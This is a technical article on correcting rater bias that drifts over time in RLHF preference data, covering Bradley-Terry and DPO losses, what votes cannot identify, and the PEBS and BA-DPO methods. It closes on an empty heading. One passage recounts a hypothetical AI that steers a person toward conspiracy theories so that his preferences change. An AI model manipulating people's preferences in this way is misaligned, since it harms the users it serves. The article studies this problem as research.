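# Modeling time-varying annotator bias when training reward models

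## Comparisons, reward models and what can change over time

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response a numerical score, meant to track how much people would approve of it. To train one, a company that builds chatbots has human raters (also called annotators or labelers) read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The company fits the reward model to many of these choices, then trains the chatbot to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

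Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract with a preference data vendor as a series of weekly deliveries over about six weeks. In that time raters can tire, pick up habits, or change what they want from a chatbot, so they might judge the same two responses differently in the last week than in the first. To deal with this, statisticians can fit a correction for each rater or each week, let the scores themselves change over time, or give older comparisons less weight. Some of these methods aim to estimate the preference that held steady throughout and others the preference people hold now, and the two can differ greatly.

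### From comparisons to scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recount, began as a model of games between players. Responses take the place of players. If response $y$ has score $r(y)$ and its rival $y'$ has score $r(y')$, the chance that a rater prefers $y$ is

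$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Responses with equal scores each win half the time, and adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so comparisons determine scores only up to a constant. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, measured in logits. A response that wins 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and leads by ln 1.5, or about 0.41 logits. A lead of one logit corresponds to winning 73% of the time. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the difference between the reward model's scores for two responses is likewise the log odds that a rater will prefer one to the other.

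Training means choosing the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For $N$ comparisons, each with a prompt $x_i$, a preferred response $y_i^+$ and a rejected one $y_i^-$, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Training a reward model on comparisons is logistic regression on pairs of responses. The loss on a comparison is small when the model scores the preferred response higher (0.13 for a lead of two logits) and large when it scores that response lower (2.13 for a deficit of two).

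Reward modeling has far fewer comparisons per item than player ranking, and this matters for drift. A league has few players and many games. Sun and colleagues cite a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million votes, whereas a reward model's training set often has only half as many comparisons as responses, because each response appears in a single pair. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for every response, so the network has to predict scores from features of the text. Any feature that raters consistently favor, including length, therefore raises the scores of responses that no rater has seen.

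A developer can also do without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual RLHF objective, which maximizes reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model $\pi$ under that objective has a closed form, and solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the remaining expression into the loss above and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Because the likelihood is the same, a shift in the raters' judgments distorts DPO's implied reward just as it distorts an explicit one.

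### One preference for the whole period

The loss does not take into account when a comparison was made. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual training record as containing only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Choices from the first and last weeks count equally, and swapping their dates would not change the fitted scores.

That is harmless if all the choices come from one fixed preference, as the standard derivation assumes. Rafailov and colleagues assume a static dataset generated by one hidden reward function. Sun and colleagues spell out what this requires of raters. Each response has a fixed true score, and a rater adds a personal bias to each of the two responses and picks the one with the higher total. The difference between the two biases is an independent draw from a single logistic distribution centered at zero. Suppose that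 in week five most raters lean toward long answers. That week, the draws for a pair with one long response are no longer centered at zero, and the model has no parameter to represent the shift.

More data does not fix this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect when a fraction $f$ of the choices comes from raters whose chance of preferring a response has shifted by $\delta$. The overall share of wins shifts by $f\delta$, whatever the size of the dataset, because averaging cancels independent errors around a fixed center but not a shared bias. In their example, the share rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted difference between the responses grows by about 0.12 logits. They hypothesize that strain from working with distressing material causes such a shift, but the calculation holds for any cause. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024),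 in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, make the related point that methods that ignore time treat changes in preferences as label noise and weight outdated choices as heavily as recent ones.

### Output shift, rater drift and preference change

A batch is the set of comparisons collected in one period, such as a week. If longer responses win more often in the sixth batch than in the first, the cause may be a change in the responses, in how raters judge them, or in what people want.

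Output shift is a change over time in the responses that raters see. It is nearly routine because companies try to collect comparisons on the outputs of their current models, as Lambert explains, and those models change. For example, a weak model in week one might pad its long answers with repetition, while its successor in week six fills them with worked steps. Longer answers would then win more often even though every rater applies the same standard. One fixed score function can still describe all of the data if the reward model can distinguish padding from worked steps. A reward model that can't distinguish them would attribute the improvement to length.

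Rater drift is a change over time in how raters judge the same responses that does not reflect a change in what should be rewarded. For example, a rater might check every claim in week one, but by week six be working to a quota and pick the longer answer because it looks thorough. With enough time and no distractions, she would choose as she did at the start.

Preference change is a change over time in what people want from a response. For example, a chatbot's users may start with quick factual questions and later use it to study for exams. They then want full explanations, and raters who judge on their behalf choose those responses more often. Son and colleagues list new information, a change in who is answering, and social influence among the causes.

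An analyst can look for output shift because the responses are on file. Rater drift and preference change are much harder to separate. In both, the same person would judge the same pair differently in week six, and they differ in whether the new judgment should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make a similar point with a toy example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. An AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories, after which he wants more of them. Most readers will object to that influence, but it can look welcome when the same equations are paired with a more flattering story. They conclude that the right standard may not be identifiable from the formal structure alone. Raters who read a chatbot's long answers all day and come to like them present the same problem. Deciding whether they have grown careless or learned something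 requires outside information, such as the written instructions or evidence from actual users.

Some instability comes from raters who have no real preference to report, rather than from drift or preference change. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings, where one person had scored an identical exchange more than once with results at least 15 points apart on a scale that runs to 100. They classified 25 of these as cases where the rater had no real preference; one person scored the same two-line greeting 10, 50 and 100. In pairwise comparisons, this kind of scatter pulls win shares toward 50% but has no trend over time. The paper also counts consistency over time among the marks of a genuine preference. That is a sensible way to screen out empty answers, but it would also flag a person whose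 preferences had really changed.

### What to estimate

Let $r_t(y)$ be the score that the raters of batch $t$ would give response $y$. If these scores change from batch to batch, an analyst who needs a single score per response has to choose one of three targets.

The stable preference signal is the part of a response's score that is the same in every batch. It is the natural target when scores change because of rater drift. Separating it from the bias requires a convention, such as assuming that raters judged soundly at the start. Without one, scores of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 logits in successive batches could be a constant 0 plus a bias that grows from 0 to 1.2, or a constant 0.6 plus a bias that runs from −0.6 to +0.6.

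Son and colleagues target the current preference, which is the score in the latest batch, and treat present preferences as the most important. They note that future users will still be using a model aligned to past preferences. Their choice of target assumes that the latest judgments are better than the old ones, or at least more relevant.

The standard loss gives each response an average score over the period, one that reproduces its share of wins across all batches. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) analyzes the parallel case in which different people disagree. A single Bradley-Terry model fit to their conflicting choices acts as a voting rule that, in the ideal case, ranks responses by their Borda score, the average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. In practice, finite data and the need to generalize across prompts make this ranking approximate. Such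 an average would be a fair compromise if each batch came from a different group of users with an equal claim to be heard, but it is hard to defend when the last batch supersedes the first or is corrupted.

Statistical methods cannot determine whether to favor a person's past or present preferences. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define alignment when preferences change, including judging by the initial preferences, by the final ones, and by whatever the person wants at each moment. Every definition either gave the AI a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. Their problem is harder than fitting a model to a finished dataset because their AI's actions can change the person's preferences. But anyone who fits a score to comparisons that drift over time still favors either past or present preferences,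 knowingly or not.

### A running example

Raters compare a longer response with a shorter one in four batches of equal size. The two responses are equally good in every other respect. The pairs are of the same kind in every batch, which rules out output shift. Length is a realistic choice because Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by public vote, adds response length to its Bradley-Terry regression to separate style from substance. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also controls for length.

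In the first batch the raters do not care about length. In each later batch their liking for it grows by 0.4 logits. The Bradley-Terry formula turns each liking into a share of wins:

| Batch | Liking for length (logits) | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 69.0% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 76.9% |
| One fit to all four | 0.57 | 63.9% |

The last row takes two steps. A reward model that ignores dates has one quantity to fit here, the gap $g$ between the score of the longer response and that of the shorter. The slope of the loss with respect to $g$ is $\sigma(g)$ minus the observed share of wins, so the loss is smallest where the two are equal. The share over all four batches is the plain average of the four percentages, 63.9%, and the gap that yields it is ln(0.639/0.361), or 0.57 logits. (The average of the four likings is 0.6. The fit falls a little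 short of it because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows.)

Under reading A, the trend is rater drift. The raters judged soundly in the first batch and then developed a habit of favoring longer responses, so the right gap is 0 and the reward model should score the two responses equally. Under reading B, the trend is preference change. People have come to want longer responses, so the right gap is the present one, 1.2. The pooled fit is wrong either way, 0.57 logits too high under reading A and 0.63 too low under reading B. It predicts that the longer response wins 63.9% of the time, while today's raters pick it 76.9% of the time.

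With 1,000 comparisons in each batch, the 95% interval around the pooled estimate runs from roughly 0.51 to 0.64, which excludes the current preference of 1.2. A larger dataset would only narrow the interval around the same number. The pooled estimate also does not depend on the direction of the trend. If the four batches had arrived in the opposite order, with the preference for length falling from 1.2 to 0, the estimate would still be 0.57, although the current preference would be 0.

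Training a chatbot on the scores can magnify the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, for the ideal model under the RLHF objective, a change in the gap between two responses' scores multiplies the odds of writing one over the other by the exponential of that change divided by the penalty strength. At a penalty strength of 0.5, the pooled fit multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the longer response over the shorter by about 3.1. The correct factor is 1 under reading A and 11 under reading B.

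## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about a rater

Raters differ in how harsh they are, which features they favor and how carefully they read, and all of this can change from week to week. Some of these differences have no effect when a rater only chooses between two responses. Others alter the choice, and an analyst can try to estimate and subtract them. But the analyst cannot determine one part of the estimate from any amount of data, and readings A and B of the running example differ in that part.

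### Severity cancels

Severity is how harshly a rater scores everything, whatever its content. Suppose rater $k$ marks every response down by $s_k$ logits. The chance that she prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$\begin{aligned}P_k(y \succ y') &= \sigma\big((r(y)-s_k)-(r(y')-s_k)\big)\\ &= \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).\end{aligned}$$

When a rater compares two responses, her severity affects both scores equally and cancels out, so a rater who grows harsher each week still makes the same choices. Pollitt and Elliott (2003), in *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system*, describe an exam method with this property, in which examiners compare two scripts directly instead of judging each against an internal standard.

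Unlike direct comparisons, scores on a scale depend on how severe the rater is. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, model such scores with the many-facet Rasch model from psychometrics. In this model, the log odds that a rater gives a 7 rather than a 6 are the quality of the response minus the difficulty of the prompt, the rater's severity and a threshold for that step. A rater whose severity rises by 0.4 logits therefore tends to give everything lower scores. This change also biases comparisons if a company has raters score responses one at a time and pairs them up afterwards. A response that a rater scored in week one would then have an advantage over an equally good one that she scored in week six, equal to the increase in her severity. Direct comparisons have a limitation too, as Katoch and colleagues note, because a vote cannot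 show that both responses are bad.

### Effects that change the vote

A rater may favor whichever response she sees first. Let $o$ be 1 if she sees $y$ first and −1 if she sees it second, and let $b_k$ be the strength of her habit in logits. Then

$$P_k(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')+o\,b_k\big).$$

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for language models that act as judges, and it applies unchanged to people. If a rater sees one pair in both orders, the average of the two log odds of picking a given response is the gap between the scores, and half their difference is $b_k$. Averaging the probabilities instead would give the wrong gap. With a gap of 1.2 and a position effect of 0.8, the rater picks the better response 88.1% of the time when it comes first and 59.9% when it comes second. Those probabilities average 74.0%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.04.

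A rater's position effect, $b_k$, can be measured without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose a rater compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and each time sees the first-named response first. When the three log odds are added, the scores cancel and $3b_k$ remains. Cai and colleagues prove that votes determine both the scores and the position effect if and only if comparisons link all the responses and the display orders around at least one such loop do not balance out. The effect can be large and can run in either direction. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen language models as judges and reported estimates from −2.40 to +1.74 logits.

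Attribute bias is a rater's extra liking, in logits, for responses with a given feature. Write $a(y)=1$ if response $y$ has the feature and 0 if it does not. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, a version of DPO with a bias parameter for each rater, model the vote as

$$P_k(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')+\theta_k\,(a(y)-a(y'))\big).$$

If both responses are long, or neither is, the length bias cancels, as severity does. If only one is long, that one gains $\theta_k$. The analyst has to choose the right feature to model. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges that Xu and colleagues tested, chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content every time, but it marked down answers padded with obvious filler. A parameter for word count would combine those two reactions.

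Raters also differ in sharpness, meaning how reliably they pick the response with the higher score:

$$P_k(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r(y)-r(y'))\big).$$

A rater with sharpness $\alpha_k=0$ chooses at random. If fatigue halves a rater's sharpness from 1 to 0.5, she picks a response that leads by 1.2 logits 64.6% of the time instead of 76.9%. Votes determine only the ratios between sharpness values, because doubling every $\alpha_k$ and halving every score leaves every probability unchanged. Sun and colleagues make the same point when they absorb the noise scale into the scores. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgments, fits a similar slope and an offset for each clinician. With both in the model, the answer that the question's author preferred always ranked in the top three of five, but without them it ranked last at least once.

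A change in the raters' sharpness could also explain the running example. If the longer response was always 1.2 logits better and sharpness rose from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and then 1, the predicted win share would match the example in every batch. Pairs of equal length but unequal accuracy could distinguish this explanation from a changing length bias, because sharpness scales every gap by the same factor, while length bias doesn't affect those pairs.

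### Why votes leave the common level open

For attribute bias, a simple argument shows what the votes cannot determine.

1. However many votes an analyst collects, they can reveal at most the probability with which each rater prefers one response in each pair.
2. In the attribute-bias model, that probability depends only on the logit $r(y)-r(y')+\theta_k(a(y)-a(y'))$.
3. Raise every rater's bias $\theta_k$ by $c$, and lower the reward of every response that has the attribute by $c$. The bias term goes up by $c(a(y)-a(y'))$ and the difference in reward goes down by the same amount.
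4. The logit has not moved, so neither has any probability, whatever the value of $c$.

The votes therefore provide no evidence for one value of $c$ over another, but they do determine the differences between raters' biases. If two raters judge the same pair, the reward gap is the same for both, so subtracting one rater's log odds from the other's leaves $\theta_k-\theta_{k'}$. Suppose one rater picks the longer response 59.9% of the time and another picks it 76.9% of the time. Their log odds are 0.4 and 1.2, so their biases differ by 0.8. The biases themselves could be 0.4 and 1.2 with a true gap of 0, or −0.4 and 0.4 with a true gap of 0.8.

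Ferrara and colleagues prove this in general in Theorem 3. All best-fitting solutions assign the same probability to any given vote, and they differ only by the shift $c$ and by a constant added to the rewards of both responses in a pair, which does not affect any comparison. Corollary 4 splits each bias into the raters' average and a personal deviation, and the votes determine the deviations but not the average. The choice of $c$ still matters, because at a penalty strength of 0.5, moving 1.2 logits from the biases into the reward accounts for the factor of 11 between readings A and B in the odds of writing the longer response.

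More comparisons do not help to estimate the bias coefficient, as Xu and colleagues confirmed on judgments by four language models. They held the coefficient at different values, refitted the other parameters and measured how much the fit worsened. The fit did not worsen in any of 48 sets of judgments, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Software will still return an estimate, because most fitting procedures include a penalty or a prior that favors small parameters, and that preference determines the value of $c$. In the running example, a penalty on squared biases alone would give biases of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and a gap of 0.6, which is wrong under both readings. The prior that Xu and colleagues analyze treats any part of the apparent quality that correlates with the attribute as bias. In test sets built so that elaboration carried no information, this correction added 0.20 to 0.32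 to the share of the best answers found for five biased judges. On real summaries, where people did score longer ones higher, it lowered that share from 0.52 to 0.43.

One design does produce an estimate from the votes. It shows judges the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and gives both versions a single quality score. Using a single score assumes that elaboration deserves no reward. In the running example, this would fix the gap at 0 and so presuppose reading A.

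Preferring the simpler explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any reward function is compatible with a person's behavior, given a suitable account of how she falls short of pursuing it. A preference for short descriptions does not single out the sensible account, and they conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions from outside the data. Their setting allows any kind of irrationality. The attribute-bias model is much more restrictive and leaves only one number per attribute undetermined, but readings A and B differ in that number.

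### Connected raters

Theorem 3 requires the raters to be connected. Two raters are linked if both have judged the same pair and only one response in that pair has the attribute, and the raters are connected if a chain of links joins every two of them. If Ann and Ben share one such pair, and Ben and Carla share another, the difference in bias between Ann and Carla is the difference between Ann and Ben plus the difference between Ben and Carla. If the raters fall into separate groups, each group has its own undetermined constant, so biases cannot be compared across groups. If a rater saw only pairs whose responses were equally long, we cannot tell from her comparisons how much she favors length.

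Ferrara and colleagues point out that randomly assigning raters to comparisons connects the raters. This assumes several votes per comparison. If each pair gets a single vote, as often happens in reward modeling, no two raters share a pair, so none are connected.

### From raters to batches

Ferrara and colleagues treat only raters, so extending their result to batches is an inference. Their proof uses the rater's index only to mark which votes share a bias parameter, so the same algebra applies if we replace rater $k$ with batch $t$ and let all the votes in a batch share a bias $\theta_t$. Two batches are then linked if raters judged the same pair in both. The running example in effect meets this condition, because its pairs are of the same kind in every batch and so have the same true gap.

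| Batch | Longer response wins | Bias if the true gap is 0 | Bias if the true gap is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 59.9% | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 69.0% | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 76.9% | 1.2 | 0 |

The votes show that the raters' preference for length grew by 0.4 logits per batch. Reading A measures this growth from the first batch and reading B from the last, and both fit every vote equally well. Under reading B, the negative numbers measure how far people's earlier preferences were from their present ones, so they need not be faults.

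If all the raters change together, their biases are identical within any one batch, so comparing them shows nothing wrong. On one pair from the running example, agreement between two raters even rises from 50% in the first batch to 64% in the last, and a quality check based on agreement would record progress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the related argument that agreement checks do not remove a bias that raters share. They add that preference datasets often include timestamps but seldom reliable rater identities, and that records of workload or earlier assignments are usually missing. An analyst could therefore estimate the change between batches from many datasets but lack the evidence to explain it.

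If only half the raters change, the votes show that the two halves have drifted 1.2 logits apart. The steady half may not be the right standard, because those raters may have missed a change in the instructions. For future work, Ferrara and colleagues mention using a rater whose bias is known to be zero. Even one such rater would settle the level and, through the links, determine everyone else's bias, but the evidence that she is unbiased has to come from outside the votes.

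The situation is worse when the later batches contain only new responses, as happens when a company always collects comparisons on its latest model. Batches one and four then have no pair in common, and each has its own free constant. If longer responses win 76.9% of the time in batch four, the reward gap and the bias in that batch add up to 1.2. The new long responses may be better, or the raters may have drifted, so the votes no longer determine even the change in bias between batches. The scores in the two batches can't be compared either, because comparisons determine Bradley-Terry scores only if they link all the responses, a classical result that *$\ell_{\infty}$-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) restates.

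Repeating old pairs in later batches is the direct remedy, but mixed pairs can also work. If raters in batch four compare a new long response with an old long one and with an old short one, the two results together imply how they would judge the old pair. This fails if the new response wins every time. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) gives Ford's 1957 condition for a unique, finite estimate, which is that a chain of wins must lead from each response to every other. No such chain can lead to a response that never loses.

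### What a reward model adds

A reward model predicts scores from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar pairs. This lets it link raters who never judged the same pair, and batches that share no responses. If the model has learned from batch one how much raters valued worked steps and length, it can predict how they would have voted on a pair from batch four. The difference between that prediction and the actual votes is an estimate of the change in bias.

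That estimate depends on several assumptions. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if a known set of features determines the reward and the reward varies smoothly with them. Their proof covers one reward function and does not model change over time. To compare batches, an analyst must also assume that the reward function stayed the same and that the responses in different batches are similar enough for the model to interpolate. Suppose the long answers in batch four are 0.8 logits better than those in batch one because they contain worked steps, and the model's features do not distinguish worked steps from padding. The fitted model would then show 0.8 logits of rater drift even though the rater had not changed.

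Even a model that meets all these assumptions cannot determine the level of bias that the raters share. Length is a property of the text, so a network can add any multiple of it to the reward while a parameter for the raters' shared bias subtracts the same amount. Ferrara and colleagues observe that the training objective has the same value either way, and that the course of training determines whether the reward or the bias parameter absorbs the shared liking for length. Two developers with identical votes but different starting values and learning rates could therefore arrive at different gaps for the running example.

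## A fixed offset for each rater

The simplest correction for bias gives each rater one constant parameter. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) does this for ratings on a scale, and Ferrara and colleagues' bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) does it for comparisons. Neither has a term for time, so a rater whose bias changes gets a single number that averages her earlier and later judgments.

### A line for each rater

PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, starts from a reward model that a developer has already trained on everyone's comparisons, and leaves that model unchanged. For each rater $k$ it adds a straight line from the model's score $\hat r(y)$ to the rating $q_k(y)$, between 0 and 100, that she gave the response:

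$$q_k(y) = \alpha_k\,\hat r(y) + d_k + \text{noise}.$$

The slope $\alpha_k$ is the number of points rater $k$ adds for each additional unit of reward. The offset $d_k$ is her general scoring level, so it is low for a severe rater.

Fitting a separate line to each rater works badly for raters with few ratings. In the sample that Raj drew from PRISM, some people had rated only six responses, and six ratings can all run high by luck. Empirical-Bayes shrinkage therefore pulls each raw estimate toward the population mean, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisier. For the offset,

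$$d_k^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_k\, d_k^{\text{raw}} + (1-\omega_k)\, d_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_k}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true offsets across raters and $V_k$ is the sampling variance of rater $k$'s estimate. The raw estimates vary both because raters differ and because each estimate is noisy. Since $\tau^2$ can't be observed directly, Raj estimates it by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the raw estimates, with zero as the floor. The method is "empirical" because this variance comes from the data, not from a prior belief. Raj applies the same procedure to slopes.

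For PRISM, Raj estimates that the variance of the offsets is 115.7, a standard deviation of about 11 points, and that single ratings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 23.5 points. Suppose a rater's scores run 20 points above the population line on average. With $n$ ratings, $V_k$ is $23.5^2/n$, and the estimate depends on $n$ as follows:

| Ratings | Sampling variance | Weight on her own data | Offset after shrinkage |
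|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.0 | 0.56 | 11.1 |
| 24 | 23.0 | 0.83 | 16.7 |
| 144 | 3.8 | 0.97 | 19.4 |

After six ratings, almost half of the 20-point excess is probably luck. After 144, nearly all of it belongs to the rater.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting ratings that the fit had not used. On a 100-point scale, the root-mean-square error was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.33 with shrunken lines, which is 8.58% lower than with the single line. On PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of responses to 150 prompts, the reduction was 9.66%. Shrinkage needs at least five ratings per rater to beat the single line and does worse than it at around three, while separate lines need 20. Shrinkage also works less well for people whose standards really are unusual, because with few ratings it treats much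 of the difference as noise. Raj reports that 28.1% of raters were worse off and recommends checking whether minority groups are among them.

### Why accuracy on pairs stays the same

Proposition 1 in the paper limits how much these adjustments can help a reward model. If a rater's slope $\alpha_k$ is positive and $\hat r(y) > \hat r(y')$, then $\alpha_k \hat r(y) + d_k > \alpha_k \hat r(y') + d_k$. The line keeps the two responses in the same order, so it cannot change which one the model predicts the rater will choose. Raj found an accuracy of 68.34% on pairs with both the single line and the shrunken lines, even though one of the 1,394 slopes was slightly negative.

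Only measures that depend on the size of a gap can improve. The average Bradley-Terry loss on unseen pairs fell by 5.7%, but the median improvement was close to zero. Raj traces the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. This is puzzling because offsets cancel in comparisons.

Most of the 8.58% gain comes from offsets. Shrinking only the offsets gave 7.46% on PRISM, and a gain of this kind appeared even after Raj shuffled the reward model's scores to remove their information. The method therefore mostly estimates how generously each person rates, a difference that direct comparisons already remove.

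PEBS matters more when a developer builds pairs from ratings by different people. Suppose Ann, whose offset is 10 points above average, gives one response 70, and Ben, whose offset is 10 below, gives another 60. Ann's response wins on the raw scores but loses 60 to 70 once the offsets are removed. Proposition 1 does not cover this case because it concerns one rater's line at a time. It also does not cover an experiment in which Raj relabeled PRISM's pairs with the corrected scores and trained new language models on them with DPO. With one model, Mistral-7B, accuracy on pairs from raters outside the training data rose by 12.9 percentage points, averaged over seven runs.

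### A bias term inside DPO

BA-DPO deals with attribute bias, which does survive in comparisons. Once the developer has named an attribute, such as length, each rater gets a bias parameter $\theta_k$ for it. Let $u$ be the gap in DPO's implied reward between the winner and the loser of a comparison. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average of $-\log\sigma(u)$, and BA-DPO adds the rater's bias to the gap:

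$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(u_i+b_i), \qquad b_i = \theta_{k_i}\big(a(y_i^+)-a(y_i^-)\big).$$

Training adjusts the language model and the bias parameters together. The bias parameters are separate from the language model, so a developer can discard them after training. If every $\theta_k$ is zero, the loss is the same as DPO's.

BA-DPO changes the weight of each vote in training. In DPO, a vote pushes the language model toward the winner with weight $\sigma(-u)$, the probability that the current model gave to the opposite result. In BA-DPO, the weight is $\sigma(-u-b)$. Suppose a rater has a bias of 1.2 toward length and the language model has no preference yet, so $u=0$. DPO gives every vote a weight of 0.5. BA-DPO gives her votes for the longer response a weight of 0.23, because her bias already makes them likely, and her votes for the shorter response 0.77.

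If the two responses are equally good, the rater picks the longer one 76.9 times in 100. Those votes push the language model toward length with a total weight of $76.9 \times 0.231 = 17.8$, and the other 23.1 votes push it away with a total weight of $23.1 \times 0.769 = 17.8$. These cancel, so the language model learns nothing about length. Under DPO, the totals would be 38 toward length and 12 away from it.

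### Planted and real biases

To test the method on a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues took 7,177 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and signed them with first names that suggest a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then voted, four on each pair. On average, they favored women's names by about one logit, and names typical of Black Americans by about the same amount. The reference model signed with each group of names about equally often. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, ordinary DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96 and of a Black-coded name from 0.52 to 0.99. BA-DPO with one bias parameter for all raters raised them only to 0.55 and 0.61. Across that model and the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the method removed 81% to 95% of the shift without lowering the quality score from a separate reward model. The test favored BA-DPO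 because the simulated raters voted according to the same formula that it fits.

The race-coded bias was harder to remove from the small model because a third of the raters were biased in the opposite direction. Their votes partly canceled the others', so the single parameter reached only 0.62 to 0.68, while the average bias was 1.13. The rest of the bias stayed in the language model.

Ferrara and colleagues then used MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 identified human raters, and kept 30,847 judgments after dropping ties. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response, and raters preferred the long response 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the small model's answers by 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the larger model's by 68. BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of the increase.

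It is hard to say whether half is too little, because a longer answer is sometimes better. The paper also compares how well the language model's implied rewards predict votes on pairs that differ in length and on pairs that do not. A model that has absorbed a length bias predicts votes better on pairs that differ. Under DPO the difference was 13 percentage points for the small model, and under BA-DPO it was 2 or less. R-DPO, which penalizes length directly, removed 77% to 89% of the extra tokens but made this difference negative, which suggests it overcorrected.

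Every important attribute needs its own parameter. When the developers declared only the gender-coded attribute in the planted data, BA-DPO removed 28% of that bias and left the race-coded bias at the level DPO had produced. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study cases in which correcting one bias shifts training pressure onto another. They also cite a 2025 result by Bu and colleagues in which two length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had good reason to favor the longer answer. A developer who removes a length bias under reading B of the running example risks the same failure.

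### Why separate offsets learn slowly

BA-DPO can use one parameter for all raters, a free parameter for each rater, or a shared mean with a deviation for each rater, $\theta_k = \bar\theta + \varepsilon_k$. The last two can represent exactly the same biases, but they behave differently in training because the average of $\theta_k$ across raters moves at a different speed in each.

Suppose $m$ raters cast equal numbers of votes, and let $G_k$ be the average push that rater $k$'s votes exert on her own parameter. Her votes are only $1/m$ of the data, so one training step of size $\eta$ moves $\theta_k$ by $\eta G_k/m$. The average of the free parameters therefore moves by $\eta\bar G/m$, where $\bar G$ is the mean of the pushes. A shared mean receives the pushes from every rater's votes, so the same step moves it by $\eta\bar G$, which is $m$ times as far, or 227 times on MultiPref. Adam,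 the optimizer in these experiments, adapts the step size to each parameter, and Ferrara and colleagues roughly estimate that it reduces the ratio to about 3.5.

The delay matters because the language model is learning at the same time and can absorb the shared bias itself. On MultiPref, free parameters reached an average of 0.42 and removed only 17% of DPO's lengthening. In the same set of runs, a single parameter for everybody reached 0.79 and removed 51%. Assigning the votes to raters at random gave almost the same result as the free parameters (16%), so knowing who had voted made almost no difference. Multiplying the language model's learning rate by four in the planted experiment also reduced the share of bias that a single parameter removed, from 93% to 72% for gender and from 84% to 55% for race.

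The deviations describe the raters well, but they do not improve the language model, which never receives a rater's identity. In the planted data, the estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98, and they predicted unseen votes as accurately as the true ones did. A company could use the estimates to find raters with strong habits while it is still collecting votes.

### Reliability and taste

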